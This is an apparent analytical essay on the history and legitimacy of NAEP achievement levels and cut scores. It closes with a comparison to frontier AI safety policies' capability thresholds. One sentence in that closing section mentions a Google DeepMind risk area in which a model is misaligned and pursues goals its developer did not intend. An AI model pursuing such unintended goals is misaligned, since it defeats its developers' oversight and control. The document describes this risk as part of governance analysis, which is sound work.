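NAEP changed while No Child Left Behind was making the word "proficient" more common. New frameworks took effect for mathematics in 2005 and for reading in 2009. Both tests gained more questions that students answer in their own words. The National Assessment Governing Board's *Committee on Standards, Design and Methodology* (2021), a set of meeting papers, also describes efforts by NCES to add questions at the lower end of the scale, where NAEP had measured students less well.

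A larger change came in early 2026, when fourth- and eighth-graders took the first reading and mathematics tests built on another pair of new frameworks. According to the National Assessment Governing Board's *Official Summary of Quarterly Governing Board Meeting* (2026) for March, about 63 percent of schools gave the test on their own devices instead of ones NAEP staff brought. Software also scored many of the written answers in reading.

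The cut scores mostly stayed where they were. The table shows the position the National Academies found when they evaluated the levels in 2017.

| | Year of the cut scores | Latest change to the descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, grades 4 and 8 | 1992 | 2004 |
| Mathematics, grade 12 | 2005 | 2009 |
| Reading, all three grades | 1992 | 2009 |

The gap between the cut scores and the descriptions opened in 1992, when editors rewrote the descriptions after the judges had finished rating. It had since grown wider because nobody had tried to set new cut scores using the newer descriptions.

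In twelfth-grade mathematics, the 2005 framework led the Board to start again with a new scale, new descriptions and new cut scores. The Board also replaced the Angoff method there with a version of the bookmark method, in which judges receive the questions in order of difficulty and mark the last one a borderline student should be able to answer. The judges no longer have to estimate a probability for every question, but someone still has to decide how likely a correct answer must be for a student to count as "able", and the test data can't settle that. Suppose the marked question has a difficulty of 280 on the invented curves used earlier. The cut score is 294 if a two-in-three chance of a correct answer is enough, and 308 if the student needs a four-in-five chance.

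Because of the reset, the Proficient levels for eighth and twelfth grade also now come from different panels, methods and scales. The National Academies thought this conflicted with the current view in mathematics education that the subject should form a coherent sequence from grade to grade.

### How a fixed number can change its meaning

NAEP's mathematics score is a weighted average of scores in several areas, and a new framework can change the weights. Suppose there are only two areas, number and algebra, and the cut score for Proficient is 295. Nora, the invented student who was good at fractions and poor at algebra, scores 310 in number and 280 in algebra. Luis scores 280 in number and 310 in algebra.

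| | Number 60%, algebra 40% | Number 40%, algebra 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Nora | 298 | 292 |
| Luis | 292 | 298 |

Only Nora is Proficient under the old weights, and only Luis is under the new ones. If there are as many students like Nora as like Luis, the percentage at Proficient stays the same and the trend line looks unbroken. But the students now labeled "Proficient" are better at algebra, and a description written for the earlier group may be wrong about them.

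The 1992 cut scores also reflect the mix of questions in the 1992 tests. The judges set higher standards for written-answer questions, and NAEP now has more of them, so combining the same judgments for today's test might produce higher cut scores.

NCES takes care to keep the scale comparable. In 2026 it gave NAEP devices to some schools that could have used their own, so that analysts could check whether the device affected scores. A study like this can show that reaching 299 is about as hard as it used to be, but to find out whether students who score 299 still have the skills in the description, someone has to compare the description with the current questions and students' answers.

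### The 2017 evaluation

In 2014 the Department of Education asked the National Academies to find out whether the levels in reading and mathematics were reasonable, reliable, valid and informative to the public. The request came through the department's research arm, the Institute of Education Sciences, which includes NCES. Christopher Edley, a law professor, chaired the 15-member committee, which studied how the Board had set the levels, what the process produced and how people used the results.

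The National Academies sent the draft to reviewers from both sides of the old dispute, including Lorrie Shepard, who had led the research for the 1993 panel, and Mark Reckase, who had defended NAEP's methods after 1998. Edward Haertel, who had criticised the judges' task, helped oversee the review. The reviewers did not have to endorse the conclusions, so their involvement doesn't mean they had come to agree.

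The committee judged the procedure much more favorably than the panels of 1993 and 1998 had. It found that the Board had documented the 1992 exercise well, had chosen panels likely to represent a wide range of views, and had worked in line with the research and knowledge of the time. It also concluded that the records contained the kinds of evidence that the testing profession's standards called for in both 1992 and 2017.

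The judges' ratings showed considerable inconsistencies, and the committee found that the Board had not resolved them before it released results by achievement level. The committee was "hesitant to make judgments about the rationale for decisions made long ago", but said some of the issues had warranted further investigation.

ACT's reports on the validity of the levels contained no comparisons with outside measures of achievement. The professional standards of 1992 did not explicitly require any, though testing programmes routinely made them. The committee made its own comparisons and found that the share of American students at NAEP Advanced was generally consistent with the shares reaching high benchmarks on two international programmes, PISA and TIMSS, and earning the higher scores on Advanced Placement exams. Significant numbers of students in other countries also performed at the equivalent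 of NAEP Advanced.

These comparisons weaken the claim that nobody could reasonably be expected to reach Advanced. They are less useful for Proficient, which causes most of the public argument, because the committee's conclusion concerned the top level. Similar percentages also don't show that the tests pick out the same students or that those students have the skills in NAEP's descriptions. People also set the other tests' benchmarks by judgment, so a match may mean only that several groups of experts were about equally demanding.

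The committee was more critical of how the levels were used. It found no official guidance on what the Board intended people to conclude from them, apart from brief statements in two policy documents. It also found that users drew many mistaken inferences, and that there was little evidence to support even the common interpretations. The descriptions might not tell readers enough about what students at each cut score could do. An evaluator who looked only at the 1992 meetings would have missed these problems, because even a carefully chosen cut score can mislead people who don't know what it is for.

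### Why the committee left the cut scores alone

The committee wrote that evidence supported setting new cut scores for reading and mathematics in every grade, but advised against doing so then. New cut scores would have interrupted the trend line while many other things were changing, including the states' own standards. The committee thought revising the descriptions could answer most of the strongest criticisms.

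If a description doesn't fit the students above a cut score, the Board can move the score or rewrite the description. Rewriting the description, much as the Board had done with the science levels in 1997, keeps the old percentages comparable and can make the published account of students more accurate. But it can't show that the cut score is set sensibly, because someone could write an accurate description of the students above any score.

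The committee wanted to protect the trend line, but it also warned that the meaning of the cut scores might have drifted so far that conclusions about trends were questionable. These positions are compatible if the trend line shows only how many students score above a fixed point. The drift is more worrying for readers who take the trend line to show how many students have mastered a fixed set of skills.

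The committee also credited the levels with a "use validity", or reasonableness "by virtue of familiarity". It meant that after some 25 years, people knew the levels, used them as stable benchmarks and relied on them in debates about schools. Familiarity has some value, since someone who has followed the Proficient percentage for years can tell whether a new figure is unusually low. But it doesn't make a mistaken description of the levels true, and the committee had also found that many of these users misunderstood them.

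It expected that the case for new cut scores would at some point outweigh the drawbacks of changing them, and it recommended considering the question on a regular cycle. It also suggested that the department say publicly that it intends to revisit the cut scores after a stated number of years.

The condition for ending the trial was narrower than the list of criteria in the law. Once the Board had shown satisfactory alignment among the frameworks, questions, descriptions and cut scores, the committee said, the "trial" designation should end. By alignment it meant that all four should fit together, so that the test covers the skills in the description and students above the cut score generally have them. Most of the missing work was in mathematics for grades 4 and 8, though the committee also wanted more checks in fourth-grade reading and twelfth-grade mathematics. It added that someone should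 evaluate the results as the law required. (The committee revised this recommendation, and several others, after first sending its report to the department.)

### Compared with 1993 and 1998

| | 1993 | 1998 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 1992 procedure | Angoff method "fundamentally flawed" | Procedures "fundamentally flawed" | Well documented and in line with the knowledge of its time |
| Different results from different questions | A reason to reject the method | A reason to reject the procedures | Unresolved when results came out |
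| Height of the levels | "Unreasonably high" | Too few students at Advanced to be believable | Share at Advanced generally consistent with other tests |
| Main advice | Stop using the method and stop reporting as in 1992 | Develop a new process, and use the levels with warnings until then | Keep the cut scores, align the descriptions, then end the trial |

Some of the facts had changed between these evaluations. The written descriptions and the separate method for long questions, both new in 1992, had become accepted practice. Evaluators could also draw on many more years of results from other tests. The 1993 panel had hoped for a better method, but 24 years later no other method had clearly replaced Angoff's.

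The judges' ratings from 1992 had not changed, however, and the 2017 committee agreed with the 1993 panel that the unexplained gaps between types of question were real. The committee was milder partly because it asked whether the Board had carried out the kinds of study that professional standards call for, while the 1993 panel had asked whether the results were good enough to publish. A testing programme can meet the committee's requirement even if its studies turn out badly, as some of the Board's did.

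The comparison with Advanced Placement exams also depends on which exam score counts as advanced work. An evaluator who chooses a 3 instead of a 4 can still conclude that NAEP's top level is too high.

The age of the levels also mattered. In 1993 the Board could have withdrawn them and lost only one or two sets of results, whereas in 2017 a change would have broken a series that states and journalists had followed for a generation. This is a good reason to hesitate before changing the cut scores, but it has no bearing on whether the judges of 1992 set them correctly. The 2017 verdict therefore clears the Board of carelessness by the standards of 1992, but leaves much of the earlier technical criticism unanswered.

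### What the Board did next

The Board adopted its new policy on achievement levels in 2018 and drew up a work plan to answer the evaluation. The policy requires published descriptions to say what students actually know. It also sets out principles for developing, validating and reporting the levels, consulting the public and reviewing the levels periodically. The principle on reviews matches the committee's request for regular checks. Until then, the Board had carried out these checks unevenly across subjects and grades.

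The largest piece of work was a set of studies, completed in 2022, that compared the descriptions with students' performance. They covered reading and mathematics in all three grades, and science, US history and civics in grade 8. In *NAEP Achievement Levels Validity Argument Report*, Davidson combined the results with earlier research and concluded that the evidence gave "a degree of confidence" in the descriptions for every subject and grade, except at the Advanced level in twelfth-grade mathematics. That level's cut score was one of the few in reading and mathematics that the Board had set since 1992, so newer cut scores did not guarantee a better match.

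The descriptions had also become easier to check. According to one of them, eighth-graders at NAEP Proficient "likely can" convert measurements within the same system, measure lengths to the nearest whole or half unit, and solve or estimate problems about area. Unlike the "should" of the 1990 descriptions, this wording allows for students like Nora, who may lack a skill that most others at the level have. It is also a more modest claim, and readers can't judge its strength without knowing what probability "likely" means.

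Davidson organised the evidence with a framework by Michael Kane, who had defended the levels against the 1993 panel. The framework separates evidence about how the panels worked, whether a cut score fits its description, and how the levels relate to outside measures. One study of outside measures linked twelfth-grade mathematics results to a survey that followed students after high school, and found that those at higher levels were more likely to go to college. Critics had wanted this kind of follow-up since 1990, but almost any sound mathematics test would show the same pattern. Only a closer analysis could show whether the chance of going to college, or of doing well there, changes meaningfully around the Proficient cut score.

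The Board accepted that more of this research was needed. In August 2023 it passed a resolution encouraging NCES to link NAEP to other data and to share the linked data with researchers.

Davidson wrote the report under a contract from the Board. The report says that it is not an independent evaluation and does not try to decide whether the cut scores are correct or whether the trial should end. The Board had done much of the work the National Academies had asked for, but the law still required an outside evaluation and a decision by the Commissioner.

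### Still on trial in 2026

After the 2017 evaluation, the Commissioner kept the levels on trial. NCES's *Scale Scores and NAEP Achievement Levels*, a web page last updated on 12 August 2025, explains that the evaluation had called for further evidence on whether the levels were reasonable, valid and informative. This description is broader than the committee's condition, which was about alignment, though the committee also asked for research on how people use the levels.

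The achievement levels almost certainly still carried the trial label in early December 2026. NCES's 2026 study of state standards repeated that the levels were on a trial basis, and the Board's minutes for March and May record no decision to end the trial. The full Board had no session on achievement levels at its August meeting, according to the National Assessment Governing Board's *Quarterly Board Meeting Agenda* (2026).

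The trial label is easy to miss. NCES's *NAEP Achievement Levels*, the page where readers can look up descriptions and cut scores, warns that NAEP Proficient does not mean meeting grade-level expectations. But the page, updated on 25 June 2026, doesn't mention the trial.

In May 2026, the Board renamed the Trial Urban District Assessment, which reports NAEP results for more than 20 large school districts, the Trends in Urban Districts Assessment. The National Assessment Governing Board (2026) explained that after 25 years the programme was no longer a trial. The achievement levels are older than the district assessment but are still officially on trial, and only the Commissioner can change that.

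### A decision without a permanent decision-maker

No permanent Commissioner was in office to make that decision. Matthew Soldner had been acting Commissioner since July 2025 and was also acting director of the Institute of Education Sciences. He also oversaw the institute's evaluation centre, whose own commissioner's post was vacant. GAO's *Institute of Education Sciences*, published on 1 December 2026, found that two people were filling five of the institute's six leadership positions.

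Peggy Carr was also an acting Commissioner during the 2017 evaluation, so that status has a precedent. The concentration of roles is more of a problem. The department commissioned that evaluation through the institute, and if it did so again, the official in charge of the institute would also have to judge the levels based on the findings. An outside organisation would still do the evaluation, but there would be less separation between commissioning it and acting on it.

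Soldner's other post raised a legal problem. On 1 October 2026, GAO's *Violation of the Time Limit Imposed by the Federal Vacancies Reform Act* concluded that his service as acting director was unlawful from 19 November 2025, when he exceeded the time limit. The ruling concerned the director's post, so it did not settle whether he could exercise the Commissioner's powers. But a decision to end the trial would have been easier to challenge if he made it while serving unlawfully as acting director.

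NCES also had far fewer people to prepare such a decision. Its staff fell from 104 in January 2025 to 12 a year later, mostly because of layoffs. Across the institute, 50 statisticians and 64 research analysts received layoff notices. According to GAO, the department also ended 108 of the institute's contracts without consulting the institute's acting director.

The institute began to rebuild in September 2025, after finding that it lacked certain skills. It hired at least nine people, including at least seven who had lost their jobs in the layoffs, and advertised at least 12 more posts. GAO still found no strategic plan for the institute's future and no plan for the staff it would need.

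These cuts did not stop the test. Congress gave NAEP $185 million for the 2026 budget year, in line with earlier funding, and the 2026 tests went ahead with few technical problems. Contractors do much of the routine work. Ending the trial, however, would require an evaluation that someone in the department has to arrange and a judgment that the Commissioner can defend, so the trial continues if a depleted agency does nothing.

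NAEP had also lost a source of independent research. EdTrust's *Joint Comment on 2026 National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP)*, which the education advocacy group submitted with others, noted reports that the contract supporting the NAEP Validity Studies panel had been cancelled. It argued that the panel had helped keep NAEP's scores valid and "worth paying attention to".

By May 2026, a panel with a narrower job had replaced the old one. The National Assessment Governing Board's *Official Summary of Quarterly Governing Board Meeting* (2026) for that month describes an eight-member Validity Panel, which works under a contract with the American Institutes for Research and planned eight evaluations for the year. Scott Marion, a Board member, asked whether there would be room for studies like the old panel's. Enis Dogan, the chief psychometrician at NCES, replied that the new contract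 focused more on NAEP's continuing operations, but that years without a main test, such as 2027, might leave time for such topics.

The new panel's alignment study would mainly review documents and look at a small subset of questions. That review can establish whether NAEP's contractors followed their procedures, but not whether the descriptions fit the students at each level. Rebecca Dvorak, who is responsible for psychometrics on the Board's staff, told members that a larger study planned for 2028 would include every question from one round of testing.

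### New descriptions for the 2026 results

The new frameworks meant that the Board had to check the descriptions again, because its policy calls for updating the published versions whenever a new framework takes effect. Work on those for grades 4 and 8 in reading and mathematics was due to begin in June 2026. When the Board's committee on standards discussed the plan in March, Marion warned that large changes to the descriptions might require the Board to revisit the cut scores. Dvorak agreed that the Board should watch for this but did not expect the 2026 changes to be large enough.

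The Board had neglected that risk in 1992. Marion's warning is hard to apply without a rule for how large a change must be to justify new cut scores. Several revisions that each seem too small to justify them can add up to a description that the original judges would not recognise.

In May 2026 the Board also voted 16 to 3 to offer more results for individual states, including twelfth-grade reading and mathematics in 2028. Some members doubted that enough states would take part, because it is hard to get students to attend and try near the end of high school. States that do take part will receive results for the Advanced level in twelfth-grade mathematics, the one level whose description the 2022 review did not support.

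The Board planned to publish the first reading and mathematics results from the new frameworks in early 2027. Unless it changes its plans, it will report them against the 1992 cut scores, a year or more before the larger alignment study is due.

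## Why the levels lasted and what legitimacy they have

If the Board keeps to its plan for 2027, it will report results against 35-year-old cut scores that GAO and two academic panels wanted it to withdraw or replace. Several explanations for why the cut scores have lasted are plausible, but most fit only part of that period.

### Who could have stopped them

The law gave the Board, which had created the levels, the power to change them. NCES, where many of the doubters worked, controlled only the trial label. According to Finn, the statisticians at NCES resisted the levels for years, and each side recruited outside experts to find fault with the other. Emerson Elliott, a former Commissioner, told Finn that a senior colleague had been "appalled" by the Board's plan, believing that a statistical agency had no business deciding what students should be able to do. But Elliott conceded in hindsight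 that he and his colleagues knew the country needed more than plain data. The two bodies eventually divided the work, with NCES responsible for the scale and the accuracy of the data, and the Board for the levels and what they mean.

This explains why a bad evaluation could not end the levels by itself. Congress could have ended them but didn't. In 1994 the House tried to take away the Board's power over the levels but gave way to the Senate. When Congress rewrote the law in 2001, it already had the 1998 evaluation, and it kept the levels.

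The trial had no end date, which made it easier to leave things as they were. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the levels had already stayed in use despite criticism from GAO and the National Academy of Education before the law called them provisional. The state-by-state tests also had a similar label, which was dropped after three rounds. In 2012 the then Commissioner expressed interest in settling the levels' status, and the department ordered another evaluation two years later, but the trial continued.

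Support from the states better explains why the levels lasted through their early years. Finn recalls that after *A Nation at Risk*, a 1983 federal report on the failings of American schools, governors wanted to know how their states compared. The Department of Education could offer only a chart of college-admission scores, which left out most students. The governors asked for performance standards on NAEP in 1990 and defended the Board in 1994. They wanted standards because state averages would let them compare states but not judge whether even the leading state was doing well enough. The levels became less comfortable for governors after 2002, when critics sometimes accused a state of lying to its citizens if its own figures looked much better than NAEP's.

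### Faults without a remedy

The critics agreed on many of the levels' faults but not on a replacement. GAO suggested standards for overall performance, the National Academy of Education's panel suggested percentiles for the short term, and the 1998 panel sketched a procedure that nobody had tried. According to the official summary of the 1994 conference, quoted in Linn's *Performance Standards* (2003), speakers agreed that setting standards was a difficult matter of judgment and that different procedures were likely to give different results. The Board could therefore ask for proof that another method was better, as it did in 1999, and nobody could supply it.

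The lack of a replacement helps to explain why the Angoff method lasted until 2005, but it explains less about the levels, which continued after the Board changed methods. NAEP could also have gone back to averages and percentiles, which needed no new method. Linn, who had co-chaired the 1993 panel, points out that some leading specialists had been advising test-makers since 1979 to avoid cut scores whenever they can. The lack of a replacement protected the levels only because the Board had persuaded most people that NAEP needed levels of some kind.

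### When the Board did change its cut scores

Albert Beaton, a statistician who helped redesign NAEP in the 1980s, had the maxim "When measuring change, do not change the measure." The National Academies' *Setting New Standards* (2017) calls this a guiding rule for the test. If the Board kept the cut scores in place to protect the trend line, we would expect it to have changed them mainly where there was no trend line.

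| Test | Earlier results to protect | What the Board did |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 1992 | One test, which the Board had called a trial | Set new cut scores |
| Science, 1996 | None reported by level | Changed most of the judges' cut scores before publication |
| Mathematics, grades 4 and 8, 2005 | Yes | Kept the 1992 cut scores |
| Mathematics, grade 12, 2005 | No, because the test had a new scale | Set new cut scores |
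| Reading, 2009 | Yes | Kept the 1992 cut scores |
| Reading and mathematics, grades 4 and 8, 2026 | Yes | Plans to keep the 1992 cut scores |

The six cases fit the pattern, though six is a small number. In twelfth-grade mathematics, the Board replaced the cut scores because the test had changed, not because evaluators had found fault with the old ones. Where a series of results already existed, no evaluation led the Board to move a cut score.

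One exception weakens the argument about the trend line. When ACT's weighting error came to light, officials changed the cut scores in reading and mathematics and corrected the results they had already published. They could do this because the scale is separate from the cut scores. As long as the scale stays the same, analysts can calculate the share of students above any new cut score in every earlier year. In the earlier example of a 5-point gain, the share of students above a cut score of 290 went from 39 to 44 percent. If the Board then moved the cut score to 300, NCES could publish a new series that went from 28 to 33 percent, which would be lower but still show the trend.

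A new cut score would still cause trouble, because the figures in old reports, speeches and state targets would no longer match the new ones, and people would suspect the Board of changing the standard unfairly. These are good reasons to change cut scores rarely, but they have more to do with public memory than with statistical measurement.

The levels were also useful for tracking change, even if the Board had put them in the wrong place. But the 1998 panel noted that any cut score would do this. Tracking change is therefore a reason to have fixed points on the scale, but it doesn't support calling one of them "Proficient".

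### What other methods would leave to judgment

Beaton, Linn and Bohrnstedt (2012) discussed other ways to choose the cut scores in *Alternative Approaches to Setting Performance Standards*, a paper commissioned by the NAEP Validity Studies panel. They thought both sides of the dispute had a case, but found it "particularly troubling" that people used levels with a tentative status as the main benchmark for state standards. They also noted that the Board's procedures still sometimes produced an Advanced cut score that virtually no student reached. And because the levels were stricter in some subjects than in others, students could appear weaker in one subject only because its standard was stricter.

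| Approach | Where the cut score comes from | What people still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | The score at which students have a stated chance of doing well later, for example in first-year college courses | Which later result counts, and how likely it must be |
| International benchmark | The point on NAEP's scale that matches a benchmark on an international test | Which test and benchmark to use, and whether its own standard was sound |
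| Base-year percentile | The score that a chosen share of students reached in a starting year | Which share to choose |
| Hybrid | A combination, such as a predictive cut score in one subject carried over to the others as a percentile | The choices above, and whether the same share should fit every subject |

Predictive levels would supply the evidence that critics had found lacking since 1990. But Beaton and colleagues point out that people disagree about what counts as success in college. One person might ask for an even chance of a B-minus, and another for a 75 percent chance of a C-plus. If a student who scores 300 has an even chance of a given grade, and the chance rises with the score as on the invented curves used earlier, requiring a 75 percent chance of the same grade raises the cut score from 300 to 322. The data would also be expensive to collect, and the approach suits twelfth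 grade better than fourth. Beaton and colleagues also doubted that three levels would always make sense, since there may be only one later result worth predicting.

An international benchmark would cost less, but it would cover only the subjects and grades that international tests cover, and the link between two tests can be weak. It would also leave the judgment to another panel, whose standards might be no easier to defend.

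Base-year percentiles would cost almost nothing to set. If the Board had used the score that half of students reached in 2000, everyone could remember the starting share and see whether it had risen. But the method is not meant to show how good is good enough, and the choice of percentiles is a matter of taste. The paper itself suggests the 95th, 50th and 25th percentiles in one place and the 95th, 75th and 50th in another.

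Beaton and colleagues preferred a hybrid. The Board would set predictive cut scores for twelfth-grade reading or mathematics, find the percentage of students who reached them, and apply those percentages to every other subject and grade. Suppose 30 percent of twelfth-graders reach the mathematics score that predicts a decent college grade. The cut score for fourth-grade science would then be the score that 30 percent of fourth-graders reached in the starting year. This would stop one subject from looking worse than another just because its judges were stricter. But the cut score would not be based on any fact about fourth-grade science, and if children really were weaker in science than in reading, the first report could not show it.

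The paper also proposed a way to write descriptions from students' answers that would work with any method of setting cut scores. A question would count as typical of Proficient if more than 80 percent of Proficient students answered it correctly and fewer than half of the students at each lower level did. This would address much of GAO's complaint and let NAEP report something about what students below Basic can do. It would not guarantee that every student in the level had every skill, since a different 20 percent could miss each question. The 80 and 50 percent cutoffs are also a choice, and the paper called them stringent and open to change.

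### Are all cut scores arbitrary?

None of these methods gets rid of judgment. Gene Glass, an education researcher at the University of Colorado, concluded in *Standards and Criteria* (1976) that every attempt to derive a cut score was "either blatantly arbitrary or derives from a set of arbitrary premises". His argument began with a suggestion that NAEP study standards, and it became famous when a journal published it in 1978. In the mid-1970s, nine judges had reviewed NAEP's citizenship and social studies questions and said what national percentage of correct answers would satisfy them. They made more than 5,000 judgments in three days, and for about half of the questions they wanted more than 80 percent. Students generally did worse than the judges wanted. Glass asked whether this showed that the schools were failing or only that the judges had high hopes. People later asked much the same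 question about Proficient.

Glass examined six kinds of method, looking for the point at which someone simply had to choose. In some methods, experts picture a minimally competent person. Glass argued that no such minimum exists for most skills, because for any reading score that a parent supposedly needs, one can find successful parents who score lower. Other methods set the cut score that causes the fewest wrong decisions, but someone must still choose how much worse it is to pass a student who should fail than to fail one who should pass.

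Glass's most striking example came from a study by Andrews and Hecht, in which the same eight judges used two methods to set a passing score for a 180-question professional exam. One method put the passing score at 69 percent correct and the other at 46 percent. Assuming questions of average difficulty and a bell curve of scores, Glass estimated that 7 percent of candidates would meet the higher standard and 63 percent the lower one.

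Glass proposed that people stop judging whether performance was good and ask only whether it was getting better or worse. He admitted that this left a smaller version of the problem, since somebody must still decide how large a decline is acceptable. Later defenders of the NAEP levels, who valued them mainly for tracking change, had in effect fallen back on the use of test scores that Glass recommended, although he wanted to track change without cut scores.

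James Popham, who later moderated the last session of the 1994 conference, and Ronald Hambleton, who became the Board's adviser, replied in 1978. They accepted that standards rest on judgment but denied that this made them capricious. Hunter, in *Defining Educational Standards and Determining Their Reasonableness*, explains that "arbitrary" can describe what a judge or tribunal decides, or what a person picks at random and without reason. Popham argued that people who use decent data, consult those affected and work systematically are not being arbitrary in the second sense. Hunter adds, citing two other specialists, that a standard can apply equally to everyone even if nobody can determine it objectively.

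Another argument in the replies was that a flawed standard is better than none. Michael Scriven also took this side, and he later helped write the scathing 1991 evaluation, so a person could defend cut scores in general and still reject the Board's.

Shepard, in *Standard Setting Issues and Methods* (1980), thought that the replies had not refuted Glass. Students just above and just below a cut score are nearly indistinguishable, however carefully people choose it. Shepard argued that a flawed standard is better than none only if somebody has to make pass-or-fail decisions anyway and the benefits outweigh the harm of misclassifying people. A licensing board has to decide who may practise medicine, but someone judging a school programme does not have to sort pupils into two groups and may learn more from other summaries of their scores.

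Popham and Hambleton's case is weaker for NAEP than for most tests, because no student passes or fails NAEP and nothing in its design requires a cut score. Linn made the same distinction in 2003 and asked what "good enough" performance was supposed to be good enough for.

### What a judgment still owes to evidence

The 1992 exercise was not capricious by Popham's test, because the judges had training, data and three rounds in which to reconsider. The Board later lowered the cut scores in mathematics but not in reading, and moved those in science. These decisions are harder to defend because outsiders could not examine the Board's reasons.

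Gregory Cizek, who had defended the Board against the 1993 panel, compares standard setting to due process in law. In a 1996 teaching text, *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Passing Scores*, Cizek defined standard setting as properly following a rational system of rules that ends in a number. On this view, how the judges reach their number is what matters. But the professional guidelines then in force, as Cizek summarised them, required more than good procedure. Test-makers had to explain why and how they set a cut score, describe the judges' qualifications, and summarise the evidence for what they said the scores meant.

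The comparison with a court also shows the limits of the Board's claim that its role was "essentially judgmental". A judge has discretion over a sentence but must give reasons for it, and cannot use that discretion to decide whether the accused was at the scene. Similarly, the Board could decide that the country should aim high without proving that the target was correct. But it owed the public a reason for setting the target where it did, and had to apply the same rule to each subject unless it could explain the difference. Its authority over policy was also not evidence that the descriptions were true.

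A judgment about where to set a standard should also take account of evidence about its effects. Hunter cites Quebec, which raised the pass mark on its provincial exams from 50 to 60 percent in 1986–87 and saw more students drop out. NAEP cannot harm individual students in that way. But its levels influenced what people thought of schools, so the Board needed to know how the public understood them.

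### Useful, right or merely familiar

Legitimacy is broader than validity. The sociologist Mark Suchman, in *Managing Legitimacy* (1995), defined it roughly as a general belief that what an organisation does is desirable or proper by the norms of some community. He called legitimacy pragmatic when people hold that belief because the organisation serves their interests, moral when they judge it to be doing the right thing, and cognitive when they can hardly imagine things being otherwise.

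The levels have had pragmatic legitimacy from the start. They gave governors a way to report on the national goals, journalists a figure that needs little explanation, and reform advocates a reason for urgency. This legitimacy does not depend on the levels' descriptions being true, and advocates may even find a level more useful if it is too high.

The levels' moral legitimacy is mixed. Supporters can point to a representative Board acting under a law, and to an open procedure that improved over time. Finn cites a 2009 evaluation, ordered by Congress, which Hambleton helped write. It found many of the Board's procedures consistent with professional standards but called for more outside evidence that the levels were valid. The 2017 committee also approved of much of the procedure. Critics have judged the levels mostly by their results, and the Board has never fully answered those criticisms.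 Under the law, the levels also remain unapproved for as long as they are on trial.

Cognitive legitimacy came later and is now probably the strongest of the three. After the 2024 results, the Campaign for Grade-Level Reading, an advocacy group, gathered the views of 50 expert panellists. Its report, *The Nation's Report Card: A Call to Action*, lists seven shortcomings of NAEP, including that it starts too late in childhood, takes too long to produce results and means nothing to the students who take it. The list does not mention how the Board set its levels. One panellist, the former Commissioner Mark Schneider, knew the history of the levels better than most. He still used the Basic cutoff, which judges had set in 1992, to measure progress when he proposed a national campaign to cut the share of students below it from 40 to 20 percent in five years.

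In 2017 the National Academies credited the levels with "use validity," which is close to this kind of legitimacy. Familiarity also makes mistakes harder to notice, because few people ask where a well-known number came from.

The levels' survival would be evidence of validity only if levels with false descriptions had been less likely to survive. The law, the governors' support and the wish for a stable series would have protected accurate and inaccurate levels alike. A wildly misplaced level might still have been dropped, because it would have clashed with other tests and drawn complaints, but complaints did not guarantee a change. After Sugrue and colleagues found in 1995 that the mathematics descriptions did not fit the students, the Board went on using the cut scores. The studies that the Board completed in 2022 are much better evidence, because they compared the descriptions with what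 students could do and could have found that the two did not match.

### Keep them or drop them?

The best argument for keeping the levels is that people will judge NAEP scores whether or not the Board does. Without official cutoffs, each politician or newspaper could choose new ones to suit the point they wanted to make. Under No Child Left Behind, each state defined "proficient" for itself. According to Linn, California schools initially had to bring 13.6 percent of fourth-graders to "proficient" in reading, while Colorado schools had to bring 77.5 percent, a gap far too wide for differences in achievement to explain. Published cutoffs that a public board has kept fixed for decades are at least harder to manipulate. The alternatives would also rest on judgment, and the Board has considerably improved its descriptions of the levels since 1992.

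Linn makes the strongest case for dropping the achievement levels. NAEP exists to follow groups of students over time. Averages and percentiles do this without a cut score, and they avoid the distortions that come from counting students above a line. Linn thought that insisting on performance standards where a test does not need them had done more harm than good. The Board had set Proficient so high that reporting most children as "not proficient" was bound to sound like proof of failure, whatever the schools were doing.

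The argument for keeping the levels mainly supports having fixed points on the scale, while the objections are mainly to the levels' names and the habit of reporting little else. The Board could keep the 1992 cut scores but call the ranges levels 1 to 4, one of the labels that Beaton and colleagues suggested for percentile standards. It could also describe each range based on students' answers and publish averages and percentiles just as prominently. These changes would preserve the trend line and remove the most misleading word, "proficient". The Board would probably lose some attention, because a headline about the share of children at level 3 is less alarming than one about how few are proficient.

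## What carries over to AI capability thresholds

Companies that build advanced AI models also have to define levels of ability and decide when a model has reached one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, describes capability thresholds as levels of AI ability that would pose a severe risk and require strong new safeguards. METR compared the safety policies of 12 companies and found that eight included conditions for halting development.

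### Who writes the lines and who decides

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, sets four thresholds for the company's Claude models. One concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Another concerns automated research, and Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include the automation of AI research.

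OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in areas such as cybersecurity. A model at High needs safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. Based on its own tests and experts' assessments, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity ability in a forthcoming model called Astra.

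Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) uses Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. One of its risk areas combines a model's ability to do AI research with misalignment, where the model pursues goals its developer did not intend. In an April 2026 update to an earlier announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) said it was adding another kind of level, Tracked Capability Levels, in certain areas.

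| | Example of a threshold | What follows | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI research automated, or AI progress twice as fast because of AI | Planned security, monitoring and testing work | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | Critical ability in cybersecurity | Safeguards during development as well as before release | Management, with advice from an internal safety group |
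| Google DeepMind | A critical level in AI research and misalignment | A documented argument for safety before broad release | An internal governance body |

The Decoder, a technology news site, describes the division of roles at OpenAI, and ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in company policies, describes Google's approval rule. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the Board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the Board. The same two officials decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and only then inform the Board and the Trust. If Anthropic wants to go ahead largely because competitors pose similar risks, the Board and the Trust must also approve. Outside reviewers can criticise a decision but cannot overrule it. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*,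 a critique of Google's policy, likewise finds that the policy relies on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

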